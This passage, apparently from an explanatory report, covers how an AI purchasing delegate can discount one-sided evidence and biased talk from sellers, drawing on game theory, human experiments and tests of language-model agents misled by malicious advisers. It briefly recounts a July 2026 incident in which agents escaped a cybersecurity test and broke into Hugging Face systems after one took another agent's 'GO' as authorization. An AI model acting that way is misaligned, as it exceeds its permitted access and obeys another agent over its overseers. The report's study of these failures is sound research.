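For example, suppose the seller of the $38,000 machine can obtain a certificate confirming that the grade was "B or better." Sound machines earn an A or a B 70% of the time and faulty ones 30%, so a machine with the certificate has a 0.70 probability of being sound, which is exactly the break-even point. If the delegate buys on the certificate alone, a seller with an A has no reason to prove it. The delegate then buys half of the machines it is offered, and the principal gains nothing on average. If sellers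 had to show the grade itself, the delegate would buy only the 27.5% with an A, and the principal would gain about $1,300 per machine offered.

In this situation, the delegate should treat silence about the exact grade as it would in the unraveling argument. It loses nothing by assuming "B or better" means a B and refusing, since it was only breaking even, and its refusal gives sellers with an A a reason to show it. It could also vary its price by grade, offering, say, $42,000 for an A and $31,000 for a B, which would again give sellers a reason to prove the better grade.

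Sellers face this pressure only because the delegate is skeptical. If it draws no conclusion from silence, they have no reason to disclose bad news. The students in Farina and colleagues' experiment were too trusting even when they knew how many balls the sender was holding back.

### Choosing what to investigate

An opponent that can influence what evidence is produced can do well even if it hides nothing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge who both believe a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and will convict if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He chooses which witnesses to call and which tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full results.

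The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts only the 30% of defendants who are guilty if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and three-sevenths of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge correctly puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 for each of these 60 and convicts them all. She is certain that the other 40 are innocent.

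The judge's average belief that a defendant is guilty is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as her prior. The prosecutor gains because she convicts once her belief reaches a threshold. Her belief falls to zero in the 40 acquittals, but that doesn't hurt him, since she would have acquitted those defendants anyway. She gains nothing from the investigation, because she reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

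A seller who chooses the test for the machine can do the same. At a price of $38,000, the seller's best test passes every sound machine and three-sevenths of faulty ones. A pass means the machine has exactly a 0.70 probability of being sound. The delegate buys 71% of the machines it is offered, even though it knows that only half are sound, and the principal breaks even.

The delegate has interpreted this test correctly, so a further discount would not help, but a better test would. Suppose the mandate forbids buying unless the probability of soundness is at least 0.90, and the seller knows this rule and believes the delegate will follow it. The seller's best test is now one that only a ninth of faulty machines pass. The delegate buys 56% of the machines, and the principal gains about $4,400 per machine offered. If no such test is available, the rule would make the delegate turn down good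 deals at probabilities between 0.70 and 0.90.

*Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about a sender who investigates in secret. If the sender can prove at least some good news, the receiver will assume the worst about anything unproven and, in equilibrium, will learn everything the sender found. The sender can then influence the receiver only by choosing what not to find out. The receiver does best when only conclusive good news is provable, because the sender then has to investigate fully to have anything worth showing.

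Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcomes are the same if the prosecutor has no legal duty to report and can conceal results, as long as the judge knows which investigation he ran and can verify what he does report. Unraveling then has the same effect as the law. Public registration of medical trials meets the first condition, since researchers have to register the design before they enroll patients. A delegate can copy this by agreeing on the test with the seller before anyone runs it.

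The result changes when the opponent already knows the truth and can only choose which true statement to make. Titova and Zhang show that a prosecutor who knows whether the defendant is guilty cannot reach a 60% conviction rate. That rate would require him to make the convincing statement in only three-sevenths of the innocent cases. But he would want to make it in all of them, and a judge who expected that would not convict on it. She therefore convicts only the 30% of defendants whose guilt he can prove.

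The prosecutor can get back to 60% if the innocent defendants differ in some provable way. Suppose three-sevenths of them have no alibi. He can then truthfully say that "the defendant is guilty or has no alibi" in exactly the 60 cases he wants. Titova and Zhang prove that when the receiver has two options and the possible situations vary continuously, some equilibrium always gives the sender as much as controlling the investigation would. With a finite number of situations, the sender can come close if none of them is very likely. The "B or better" certificate works the same way. No plan for revealing the grade, even one fixed in advance, would sell more machines at $38,000.

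When the receiver has three or more options, the sender may be unable to carry out its ideal plan. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a product whose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The buyer will buy a bundle with an add-on if expected quality is at least 0.75, only the basic product if it is at least 0.50 but below 0.75, and otherwise nothing. The seller earns 1 from the bundle. If it earns 0.5 from the basic product, its ideal plan is an equilibrium. If it earns 0.6, the ideal plan would sell only the basic product at some qualities as high as 0.83. A seller with quality 0.80 would instead prove it and sell the bundle, so that plan is not an equilibrium. A delegate that can offer several deals may therefore learn more than one that can only say yes or no.

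### A rival advocate

Courts deal with one-sided evidence by hearing the other side. A rival with access to the machine's file could present that side to the delegate. In the example of the faulty machine with twenty records, the seller showed only the As and Bs. If a rival dealer then shows the Cs and Ds, the delegate has the whole file, and even a naive update gives the right answer.

The rival still helps if time is short. Suppose each side may show only six records. If the machine is unsound and the rival shows six Ds, the naive odds are about 170 to 1 against soundness. For a typical sound machine, the seller would show six As and the rival four Cs and two Ds, and the naive odds would be about 170 to 1 in favor. The delegate reaches the right decision in both cases without modeling how either side chooses its records.

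Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examine when competition of this kind brings out all the relevant information. If the decision maker is sophisticated and knows which facts are relevant and what each party wants, competition may be unnecessary, because skepticism can be enough. Without that knowledge or sophistication, competition is not generally enough, but it can help when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate one of the paper's conditions as follows: all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known.

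The seller and the rival dealer meet that condition as long as both hold the records. If the machine is sound, the seller wants the delegate to know, and if it is faulty, the rival does. Two dealers who sell the same model would not meet the condition on every question. If the model has a design flaw, neither wants the delegate to find out, and hearing from both may only make the delegate more confident in the model.

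A rival can also affect whether anyone argues at all. In Hafer and Landa's *Cognition, Argumentation, and Informed Choice* (2018), an argument either persuades a listener or fails, and a Bayesian listener counts a failure against the speaker's position. Arguing doesn't change the listener's view on average, but it makes that view less predictable. Speakers in this model dislike that risk, so a lone speaker who faces only Bayesian listeners prefers to say nothing. Even with very many possible positions, the speaker will argue only if most listeners ignore arguments that fail to persuade them. An active speaker on the opposite side makes arguing more attractive.

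The result depends on the speaker's dislike of risk. Like the prosecutor, a seller has little to lose by arguing if the delegate would otherwise refuse its machine. But if the delegate is already inclined to buy, the seller may prefer not to have its best argument tested, and a rival's criticism might prompt the seller to make it.

Most two-party negotiations have no such rival. Another dealer might gladly criticize the machine but is unlikely to have seen its file. The principal could hire someone to argue against the purchase, or instruct a second AI agent to do so. This critic can find flaws in the seller's analysis and suggest other readings of the records the seller showed, but it cannot produce records that only the seller has. A critic told to object will also object to sound machines, so the delegate has to discount its arguments as well. A mechanic who used to service the machine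 may be more useful than a skilled critic, because the mechanic has evidence of their own.

### Letting the delegate choose what to check

A delegate with no rival to consult can still ask for particular evidence. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a listener who can check only one of the facts that matter. For example, an employer wants to hire an applicant only if their performance in two previous jobs was good on average, but has time to call just one former employer. The applicant knows how both jobs went and wants to be hired regardless.

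Suppose performance in each job is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the employer should hire if the total is at least 1. An employer who ignores the applicant, calls the first reference and hires on a score of 0.5 or more will be wrong a quarter of the time. If the employer lets the applicant choose the reference but requires a score of at least two-thirds, the error rate falls to one in six, and no other rule does better. The applicant's choice is useful here because the employer requires a higher score to allow for it.

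In other cases, the listener should choose what to check. Suppose the machine is worth buying only if at least two of its three main parts (the bearing, the motor and the gearbox) are good. Each part is equally likely to be good or bad, independently of the others, and the delegate can have only one taken apart. These numbers come from another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples.

| Rule | Share of wrong decisions |
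|---|---|
| The seller picks any part to show, and the delegate buys if it is good | 3/8 |
| The delegate always checks the bearing, and buys if it is good | 1/4 |
| The seller names two good parts, the delegate tosses a coin to choose which to check, and buys if it is good | 3/16 |

Under the last rule, a seller with two good parts can name them and always make the sale. A seller with only one has to name a bad part as well, and the coin toss exposes it half the time. No rule based on a single check makes fewer mistakes. The coin toss has to come after the seller's claim, and the seller must not be able to predict it. If the seller knew which part the delegate would check, one good part would be enough, and the error rate would go back up to 3/8. A software delegate that always picks the same part in the same circumstances would have this weakness.

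When only two facts matter, Glazer and Rubinstein show that the best rule is wrong at most a third of the time. If a share δ of requests deserve a yes, rejecting every request is wrong in a share δ of cases. Checking one of the two claims at random is wrong in at most (1 − δ)/2 of cases, because every undeserving speaker has to lie about at least one of them. Whatever δ is, one of those figures is a third or less. They also prove that in this case the listener need not commit to the best rule in advance, because the speaker has a best reply to it that leaves the listener no reason to depart from it.

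The delegate can apply the same idea to the inspection file by naming the record it wants to see, such as the one from a randomly chosen date. If the file holds ten records, an A from the named date is strong enough evidence to justify paying $38,000, while an A picked by the seller is not. At lower prices, the revelation effect can make the seller's choice of record worth more to the principal than the delegate's.

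A specific request also makes silence easier to interpret. A seller who shows two good records and doesn't mention the rest could be saving the delegate's time, but that wouldn't explain refusing to show last March's inspection, which both sides know took place. If one record in ten goes missing for innocent reasons, the delegate should lower the probability of soundness to about 0.27 after the refusal, as in the earlier table.

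The delegate can name only records it knows or suspects exist, and it may not know which one matters. A court can order a party to produce a document, but the seller of a machine can decline a delegate's request, and if it has other buyers it may prefer to deal with someone who asks less. The seller can also learn from the delegate's questions what the principal is worried about, and use that to choose its next argument. Requesting records won't settle a claim that nobody can check, such as the seller's statement that another buyer is coming at four. When the delegate can't get the seller's records, it can make its offer conditional on an inspection by an engineer it chooses, at a time the seller does not know in advance.

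## How the opponent's motives set the size of the discount

Many of an opponent's claims have no record that the delegate could ask to see. For example, a seller may say that a machine will need fifty hours of servicing a year, or claim to want to close the sale this week. How far the delegate should believe such a claim depends on what the seller gains from being believed. In most negotiations the two sides' interests conflict only in part, because both want a deal if a good one exists and disagree mainly about its terms. Sperber and colleagues (2010), in a review of how people guard against being misled, write that other people's interests often overlap with our own but rarely match them exactly.

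### How much a biased speaker can say

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed how much cheap talk can convey when interests partly conflict. Their best-known example can be adapted to a service contract. Suppose the seller knows how many hours of service the machine will need each year, and the delegate knows only that every figure from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The delegate wants to buy exactly the hours needed. The seller wants to sell ten more than that, but no more, because a customer that finds it bought far too much will cancel. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the hours bought and the hours it prefers.

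The seller cannot credibly give a precise figure. If the delegate believed it, the seller would add ten hours. If the delegate subtracted ten from every figure, the seller would add twenty, as Farrell and Rabin point out. A fixed correction worked when the seller reported the best of ten test readings because the seller could not invent a reading, but it can invent a number of hours.

Vague messages can still be credible. Suppose the seller says "light use" when the machine needs less than 30 hours and "heavy use" otherwise. The delegate buys the average for the reported range, either 15 or 65 hours. If the machine needs 25 hours, the seller would like to sell 35. Saying "heavy" would overshoot that by 30 hours, while "light" undershoots it by only 20, so the seller tells the truth. At exactly 30 hours, the seller wants to sell 40, midway between 15 and 65, so it is indifferent between the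 two messages.

Crawford and Sobel show that every equilibrium has this form. The speaker reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. If b is the speaker's bias as a fraction of the whole scale (here 0.1), the number of ranges can be at most the largest whole number N for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1

| Extra hours the seller wants to sell | Most ranges it can distinguish | Delegate's typical error (root mean square) |
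|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5.7 hours |
| 5 | 3 | 12.6 hours |
| 10 | 2 | 17.6 hours |
| 20 | 2 | 24.7 hours |
| 25 or more | 1 | 28.9 hours |

In the last row, the delegate learns nothing. Suppose the seller wants to sell 30 hours more than the machine needs and tries to say "light" only for machines that need almost no servicing. The delegate would then buy close to 0 hours after "light" and about 50 after "heavy". But even if the machine needs no servicing, the seller wants to sell 30 hours, which is closer to 50 than to 0. It will say "heavy" every time, so the delegate should ignore what it says.

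The ranges also get wider in the direction the speaker wants to exaggerate. With a bias of ten hours, "light" covers 30 hours and "heavy" covers 70. The delegate can therefore take a statement against the seller's interest more literally than one in its favor.

These figures are the most that talk can achieve. In theory the delegate can always ignore everything it hears, and then the seller has no reason to say anything meaningful. Farrell and Rabin call this outcome absurd when the two sides want the same thing, because people who share a language start from what the words usually mean. The delegate should consider the seller's motive for each claim separately, since a seller may have a large bias about the machine's condition and none about which loading dock the truck should use.

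### Why talk can matter in bargaining

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, found that cheap talk can be informative even when two sides are bargaining over price, where every dollar one gains the other loses, if the talk affects whether they negotiate at all. In their model, a party that admits it is keen to trade weakens its bargaining position but makes it more likely that talks continue. Only a party with a lot to gain from a deal will accept that trade-off.

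Suppose a seller who says it is keen gets $34,000 for the machine. One who says it is in no hurry gets $38,000 if the delegate negotiates, but 40% of the time the delegate walks away. A seller who values keeping the machine at $20,000 gains $14,000 by saying it is keen and an average of 0.6 × $18,000, or $10,800, by saying it is in no hurry. For a seller who values keeping it at $32,000, the gains are $2,000 and 0.6 × $6,000, or $3,600. Each seller therefore does best by telling the truth. This works only if the delegate is willing to walk away, because otherwise every seller would claim to be in no hurry.

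Online sellers also appear to trade a lower price for a better chance of selling. In *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019) analyzed millions of bargaining exchanges and found that items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8–12% lower than other items but were 15–25% more likely to sell. A round asking price costs nothing to post, and buyers seem to take it as a sign that the seller would rather sell soon than hold out.

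If the seller names a final price, what the buyer says about how much they want the machine is useless, since every buyer will say whatever lowers the price. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026), in *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*, prove that when the price is set this way for one good and one buyer, talk from either side cannot improve either side's expected payoff. They also find that talk can help once there is more to discuss than a single price.

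In one example, a car dealer has one car, either red or blue, which cost the dealer $30. Half of buyers are "sticklers", who would pay $40 for a car in their preferred color and nothing for the other. The rest are "enthusiasts", who would pay $48 for their preferred color and $46 for the other. If the buyer says nothing, the dealer charges $46, and sticklers never buy. Suppose the buyer instead names a preferred color before learning which car the dealer has. If the color matches, the dealer lowers the price to $40 to avoid losing a stickler. Otherwise it keeps the price at $46. The dealer's expected profit rises from $8 to $9, and the buyer's expected gain rises from $0.50 to $2. No buyer does better by lying, because naming the wrong color would lower the price only of the car the buyer likes less.

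Answering questions can also hurt a buyer. In another of their examples, a seller of two goods asks which one the buyer values more and sets its prices accordingly. The seller's expected profit rises from $335 to $339, and the buyer's expected gain falls from $15 to $11. Staying silent doesn't help, because the seller can announce which answer it will assume. *Strategic Inaccuracy in Bargaining* (Hidir, 2014) studies a buyer who describes its taste before the seller makes a final offer. A fuller description gets the buyer a better-suited product at a higher price, so the buyer does best by revealing only enough to make a sale possible.

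People are more truthful in bargaining than these models predict. *Competition modulates buyers' reaction to sellers' cheap talk* (Onderstal, Shalvi and Soraperra, 2023) reports an experiment with 246 participants in Amsterdam, in which some sellers could post a non-binding price request before buyers bid. The requests helped the two sides close deals in which there was little to gain, although theory predicted they would make no difference. They were less informative when two buyers competed. In earlier experiments that Onderstal and colleagues review, talk helped mostly because many people truthfully revealed the lowest or highest price they would accept. A delegate that ignores everything a human seller says about price will miss some deals with small gains.

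High requests also raise buyers' bids, even when the requests carry no information. The same review cites evidence that this anchoring effect shrinks considerably when negotiators think about the other side's alternatives or goals before replying.

### Reasoning backwards from motives

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener knows the speaker's bias exactly, but a delegate usually has only a rough idea of how much the other side cares about the principal's welfare. Psychologists use "vigilance" to mean adjusting trust in a message to the speaker's motives and competence. *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024) describes how an ideal listener would adjust for motives.

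Let R_L(a) be the listener's reward if it takes action a, and R_S(a) the speaker's reward for the same action. The speaker values each action at

R(a) = λR_L(a) + (1 − λ)R_S(a)

where λ runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. The speaker expects a trusting listener to take action a with probability π(a | u) after hearing message u, and chooses among the possible messages with probability

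P(u) ∝ exp(β × Σ R(a)π(a | u))

where the sum is over the possible actions. The number β measures how reliably the speaker picks the message that serves it best. At β = 0 it speaks at random. The vigilant listener then applies Bayes' rule to work back from the message to its own rewards:

P(R_L | u) ∝ P(u | R_S, R_L, λ) × P(R_S) × P(R_L) × P(λ)

The agent sums over the values of R_S and λ it considers possible. This is the same conditioning rule as for selected evidence, where the speaker's motives now determine which evidence is selected.

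Suppose a salesperson offers the delegate two machines, X and Y. The one that suits the principal's work better is worth 1 to the principal, and the other is worth 0. The delegate thinks each machine is equally likely to be the better one. The salesperson knows which is better, earns a commission worth 1 on X and nothing on Y, and expects the delegate to follow the recommendation. Let β be 5.

If X is better, selling it benefits both the buyer and the salesperson. The salesperson values a sale of X at 1 and a sale of Y at 0, and recommends X with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + 1), or 99.3%. If Y is better, the salesperson values a sale of X at 1 − λ and a sale of Y at λ. A considerate salesperson with λ = 0.8 then recommends X only 4.7% of the time, so the advice "buy X" has a likelihood ratio of about 21. A selfish salesperson with λ = 0.2 recommends X 95.3% of the time, so the ratio is 1.04.

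| λ | No commission on either machine | Commission on X, salesperson recommends X | Commission on X, salesperson recommends Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.88 |

The table gives the probability that the recommended machine is the better one. The commission barely affects how much the delegate should trust the considerate salesperson, but it makes the selfish one's recommendation of X almost worthless. The delegate should trust even the selfish salesperson a good deal when the recommendation is Y, because the salesperson gives up a commission by making it.

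An opponent's goodwill protects the delegate only while the opponent's stake is modest. If the commission were worth 10 instead of 1, the considerate salesperson would nearly always recommend X, and the probability that X is better, given that recommendation, would fall from 0.95 to 0.50. A delegate that judges its opponent's character correctly can still be badly misled if it underestimates what the opponent stands to gain.

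A delegate that doesn't know which type of salesperson it faces can average over both types, as it did for unknown selection rules. If the types are equally likely, the delegate should put the probability that X is better at 0.67 after hearing "buy X".

### How people weigh motives

Oktar and colleagues first tested the model on 77 Americans. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* reports two larger preregistered experiments. In the first, 626 people imagined getting advice about a credit card, a house or a medicine. In the credit card version, a stranger, a neighbor, a close friend or a romantic partner recommended a card and stood to earn a referral bonus of nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000. For each of the sixteen combinations, participants rated how strongly they agreed that the card was much better for them than others. They also rated how much each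 adviser cared about them and how attractive each bonus was, and the researchers used those ratings as inputs to the model.

Participants trusted advice less as the bonus grew, and the drop was smaller for advisers they thought cared about them. Across the sixteen combinations, the model's predictions correlated with average ratings at .96 for the credit card, .94 for the house and .99 for the medicine. The average correlation for individual participants was .60.

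A much cruder rule, which subtracts the size of the incentive from the adviser's perceived benevolence, did just as well as the Bayesian model. It explained 31.9% of the variation in individual ratings, compared with the model's 31.7%. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, with 555 people, in which adviser and listener gained together. For example, they split the referral bonus equally. In this setting, the Bayesian model predicts that a larger bonus raises trust, while the cruder rule still predicts that it lowers trust.

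Trust rose. The model's predictions had a correlation of .96 with average ratings in all three situations, while the crude rule's correlations ranged from −.21 to −.59. People therefore do more than discount advice from anyone who is being paid. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* acknowledges that they might still be switching between simple rules, adding the incentive when interests align and subtracting it when they conflict. The second experiment also excluded 83 people who had not understood that the rewards were shared.

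A delegate can use the same effect. A salesperson on commission has reason to recommend a bad machine, but one whose pay depends on the machine still running after two years does not. If the delegate can get the seller to accept part of its payment on those terms, it can believe more of what the seller says about reliability.

These high correlations don't show that people apply a large enough discount. A correlation measures whether trust rises and falls in the predicted pattern, so someone who made half of every necessary correction could still produce a correlation of 1. The researchers also adjusted the model's free parameters to fit the ratings. In Farina and colleagues' experiment, receivers moved in the right direction, but not far enough. The vignette studies also made motives hard to overlook, because they stated the incentive outright and had each person compare four sizes of it.

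### Opponents who mislead without lying

An opponent who knows many facts can choose which true statements to make. In *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) simulated listeners facing such speakers. In their example, an investigator funded by a drug company truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not. Credulous listeners, who assumed that the speaker wanted to inform them, learned quickly from cooperative speakers but were easy to mislead. Vigilant listeners, who allowed for a possible agenda, came closer to the truth even with speakers who only wanted to persuade, though they needed more messages.

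The discount makes the delegate learn more slowly. When a seller picks the best of ten inspection records, an A has a likelihood ratio of 1.53, compared with 4.5 for an A on a randomly chosen record. If a fleet of machines were all in the same condition and each had a separate file of ten records, the delegate would need selected As from about four files to learn as much as from one random A. In a short negotiation, a vigilant delegate may have to decide while still quite uncertain.

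The simulated listeners could reason perfectly about what a speaker might have said instead, which people find much harder. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2023), in *Inferring the truth from deception*, had 798 people guess the position and size of a rectangle hidden on a ten-by-ten grid. A provider named Ellie marked some points as inside the rectangle and others as outside. Some participants learned that Ellie was on their team, and others that a computer chose the points at random. A third group learned that Ellie could not lie but would earn more the worse they guessed, and that she knew they knew this. A fourth group heard the same, except that Ellie thought they trusted her. Other participants heard nothing about her motives and had to infer them from the points she marked.

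A helpful provider marks the corners, so the listener should draw a tight rectangle around the points. A hostile provider might bunch the points together inside a large rectangle, so the listener should usually draw one much bigger than the cluster. In the rounds the researchers compared, all groups saw identical clues, so any difference in the drawings had to come from what people believed about Ellie.

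More than 80% of the people told that the person providing the clues was hostile could say so afterwards. Most still drew small rectangles, much as if she had been helping. In a second experiment, 804 people saw the true rectangle after every other round. Those facing a hostile provider then drew larger rectangles, but on the whole they behaved as if the clues were random. Many wrote that they hadn't known how to interpret the clues and had guessed.

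People who heard nothing about Ellie did worse at judging her motives. When she was trying to mislead someone she believed to be trusting, only 5% recognized her as unhelpful in the first experiment and 3% in the second. When she expected suspicion and gave uninformative clues, 47% recognized her as unhelpful in both experiments. In this game, then, an unhelpful opponent who expected to be trusted was also harder to detect than one who expected suspicion.

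Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026) ran a fuller set of experiments for *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*. They conclude that people assume the provider wants to help unless feedback shows otherwise, and even then do not adjust enough. The earlier paper had suggested that people might reason better after a turn as the provider, but in the later experiments, people who had taken that turn had particular trouble learning from random clues.

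The game is abstract, and the ideal answer is calculated by assuming that people thought all rectangles equally likely beforehand. If they expected small or medium ones, drawing a small rectangle was less of a mistake than it looks. The results still fit the vignette studies. People readily trust a motivated speaker less, but they struggle to infer the truth from that speaker's choice of facts. Warning a human delegate that "the seller is not on our side" is probably the easier part of preparing them. The delegate also needs to know what a seller with a bad machine would typically show.

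Opponents also adjust to the delegate. In two studies, Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues found that people who want to deceive without lying consider how suspicious the listener is likely to be when deciding whether to mislead or be uninformative. An opponent may therefore give an obviously suspicious delegate fewer misleading facts, but also fewer useful ones.

### The cost of misjudging motives

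Suppose some dealers are candid and admit when a machine is faulty, while others are opportunists who call every machine sound. Half of all machines are sound, whoever sells them, and each costs $38,000. If a delegate believes a candid dealer, it buys only the sound machines and gains its principal an average of $6,000 per machine offered. If it believes an opportunist, it buys every machine and loses an average of $8,000 per machine offered. The delegate gains on average from believing a dealer if the probability that the dealer is candid is above 8/14, or about 0.57.

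If 80% of dealers are candid, a delegate that trusts every dealer gains an average of $3,200 per machine offered. A delegate that treats every dealer as an opportunist never buys, so it forgoes that gain. If only 30% are candid, the suspicious delegate is right not to buy, and the trusting one loses an average of $3,800 per machine offered.

The two mistakes are of similar size here, but the delegate is much more likely to notice that it was too trusting, because the machine it bought breaks down in the first month. When it turns down a sound machine, another buyer takes it, and the delegate usually never learns that the machine was sound. A delegate that learns only from its own purchases can therefore become more suspicious after each bad one and never discover that it has gone too far. The principal can check for this by following up on some refused machines, or by occasionally letting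 the delegate make a small purchase on a dealer's word.

A dealer's past honesty helps to show whether it is candid or an opportunist, but an opportunist can tell the truth in small deals so that the delegate will believe a lie in a large one. Suppose the delegate starts with a probability of 0.5 that the dealer is candid, 0.3 that it is an opportunist who lies at every chance, and 0.2 that it is a patient opportunist who is honest until a large sale comes along. When the dealer first admits that a cheap machine is faulty, the delegate can rule out the opportunist who always lies, and the probability that the dealer is candid rises to 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. Twenty more such admissions leave it at 0.71, because a patient opportunist would have made them too.

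At $38,000, a probability of 0.71 is enough for the delegate to believe the dealer about the large machine. At $42,000 the delegate needs 0.75 and should ask for other evidence, no matter how long the dealer has been honest. A record of small deals should count for little once the stakes are much larger. If the dealer once admitted a fault and lost a $40,000 sale, that is better evidence than if it did so twenty times and lost $200 each time.

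The prospect of future business can keep even an opportunist honest. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser find that repeated dealing is one of the settings in which cheap talk can create value. A dealer that expects to earn $5,000 a year from the principal for many years has little reason to lie for a single gain of $10,000. It has more reason to lie if it is about to retire or close, or if the principal has said that this is its last purchase. A delegate should therefore tell the dealer if it plans to buy again, but it has reason not to disclose that it doesn't.

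## Whether language-model delegates apply the discount

Most of the listeners in the experiments so far were people, who usually discounted too little. Whether the language model behind an AI purchasing agent does better depends heavily on the setting. Models that allowed for a speaker's motives in short stories hardly did so with real advertisements, and models that can tell good advice from bad often follow the bad advice anyway.

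### Short stories and real advertisements

An early test, *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reused tasks psychologists had designed for people. In one, two players estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones a picture contained. The second player then saw a number from the first, which was either deliberate advice or an answer the second player had secretly "spied." GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, like people, moved further toward a spied answer than toward advice, and they moved less when the players were competing. Step-by-step reasoning made the models easier to sway. They then moved more than 60% of the way to the other player's number in three of four conditions, whereas people moved 34% of the way after advice and 37% after spying.

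Wu and colleagues then gave ten language models Oktar and colleagues' stories about a credit card, a house and a medicine, with sixteen combinations of adviser and incentive. The language models rated the recommended option, the adviser's goodwill and the attractiveness of the incentive. Wu and colleagues entered each language model's ratings of goodwill and incentive into the rational vigilance model from the previous section and compared the predictions with that language model's ratings of the option. The correlations were between 0.79 and 0.91 for GPT-4o, Llama 3.3-70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and between 0.29 and 0.61 for three small models.

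Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did worse than the leading ordinary models. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini had correlations of about 0.7, and DeepSeek-R1's was 0.33. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when the recommendation was addressed to the model itself, but −0.14 when the model was helping a user who had received it. Other research, reviewed in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), found that reasoning models were harder to persuade. Both findings could be true, since a model that ignores every adviser is hard to persuade but doesn't track motives.

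For a more realistic test, Wu and colleagues took 300 random sponsorship segments from YouTube videos and removed the brand names. In separate conversations, three of the models rated the product's quality, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the channel gained from the deal. The correlations with the rational model fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Adding a sentence that told the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlation in all twelve combinations of model and prompt, eight of them significantly, but the highest was only 0.31. The rational model also fitted short transcripts better than long ones, which suggests that the extra material distracted the models from the speaker's motives.

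Part of the drop may come from the test itself. The bonuses in the stories ranged from nothing to $1,000, but a sponsor paid every speaker in the advertisements. If incentives vary less, even a careful listener's ratings will depend more on other things, such as how well the product seems to work. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the language models' ratings may have reflected the speaker's competence, which the rational model leaves out. They also had no independent measure of product quality, so the correlations cannot show whether a model discounted enough. The language models tested are several generations behind those in use in late 2026.

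### Bad advice that the models could recognize

Tasks with a right answer can show whether a model discounts enough. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six newer models three such tasks. In online commerce, the agent chose among four real listings for the same kind of item, including a scam that the marketplace later took down. In code merging, it had to pick which of four proposed code changes would fix a security hole without causing new problems. In web navigation, it followed links between real websites to look for a safe video-game download while avoiding viruses.

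Before each decision, GPT-5 sent the agent a suggestion of one or two sentences. GPT-5 had the right answer and instructions either to help the agent find it or to steer the agent away from it. In one task involving a 1969 Camaro convertible priced at about $40,000, the malicious adviser called the car a bargain at half the price of the others, and the benevolent adviser warned that the price was suspiciously low.

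| Task | Number of tasks | Success with no adviser | With malicious advice | With benevolent advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 4 | 79% | 29% | 83% |
| Online commerce | 10 | 68% | 22% | 92% |
| Code merging | 10 | 67% | 41% | 98% |
| Average | | 71% | 31% | 91% |

Malicious advice lowered the agents' success rate by 40.6 percentage points on average, and benevolent advice raised it by 19.9. An agent choosing listings at random would have succeeded 25% of the time, slightly more often than the agents that heard malicious advice. Malicious advice reduced Gemini 3.6 Flash's success rate the least, by an average of 28 points, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's the most, by 48. Models that did better alone were not reliably better at resisting bad advice (r = .28, p = .25), although eighteen pairs of model and task are too few to rule out a moderate link.

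The results for individual models are very uncertain because there were so few tasks. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 75% to zero in web navigation, a difference of three tasks out of four, but by only 10 percentage points in code merging. The average drop is much more certain, because malicious advice lowered every model's success rate on every type of task.

Robinson and colleagues also had the models rate the adviser's recommended action on a scale from −1 (works against the goal) to 1 (the best possible action). Ratings averaged −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for benevolent advice. Because the models could usually tell the two apart when asked, Robinson and colleagues attribute the failures to naive trust in the adviser. They suggest that training models to please users may have caused this trust.

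They compare this with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent had reasoned that it should not attack real infrastructure without authorization. Another agent then wrote "GO" on their shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorization and ran the code, although the message was cheap talk and its sender had no authority to give permission.

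### The vigilance harness

Robinson and colleagues built a "vigilance harness", software that controls the model's input and combines its answers. It sends the model three separate queries. The first asks which action the adviser recommends. The second omits the adviser's message and asks the model to rate that action, which gives a value v between −1 and 1. The third asks what the model would do with no advice.

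The harness keeps an estimate, λ, of how far the adviser can be trusted, which starts at 0.5. It first turns the rating into two likelihoods:

L(benevolent) = (1 + v) / 2

L(malicious) = 1 − L(benevolent)

It then applies Bayes' rule to get a posterior probability that the adviser is benevolent:

P = L(benevolent) × λ / [L(benevolent) × λ + L(malicious) × (1 − λ)]

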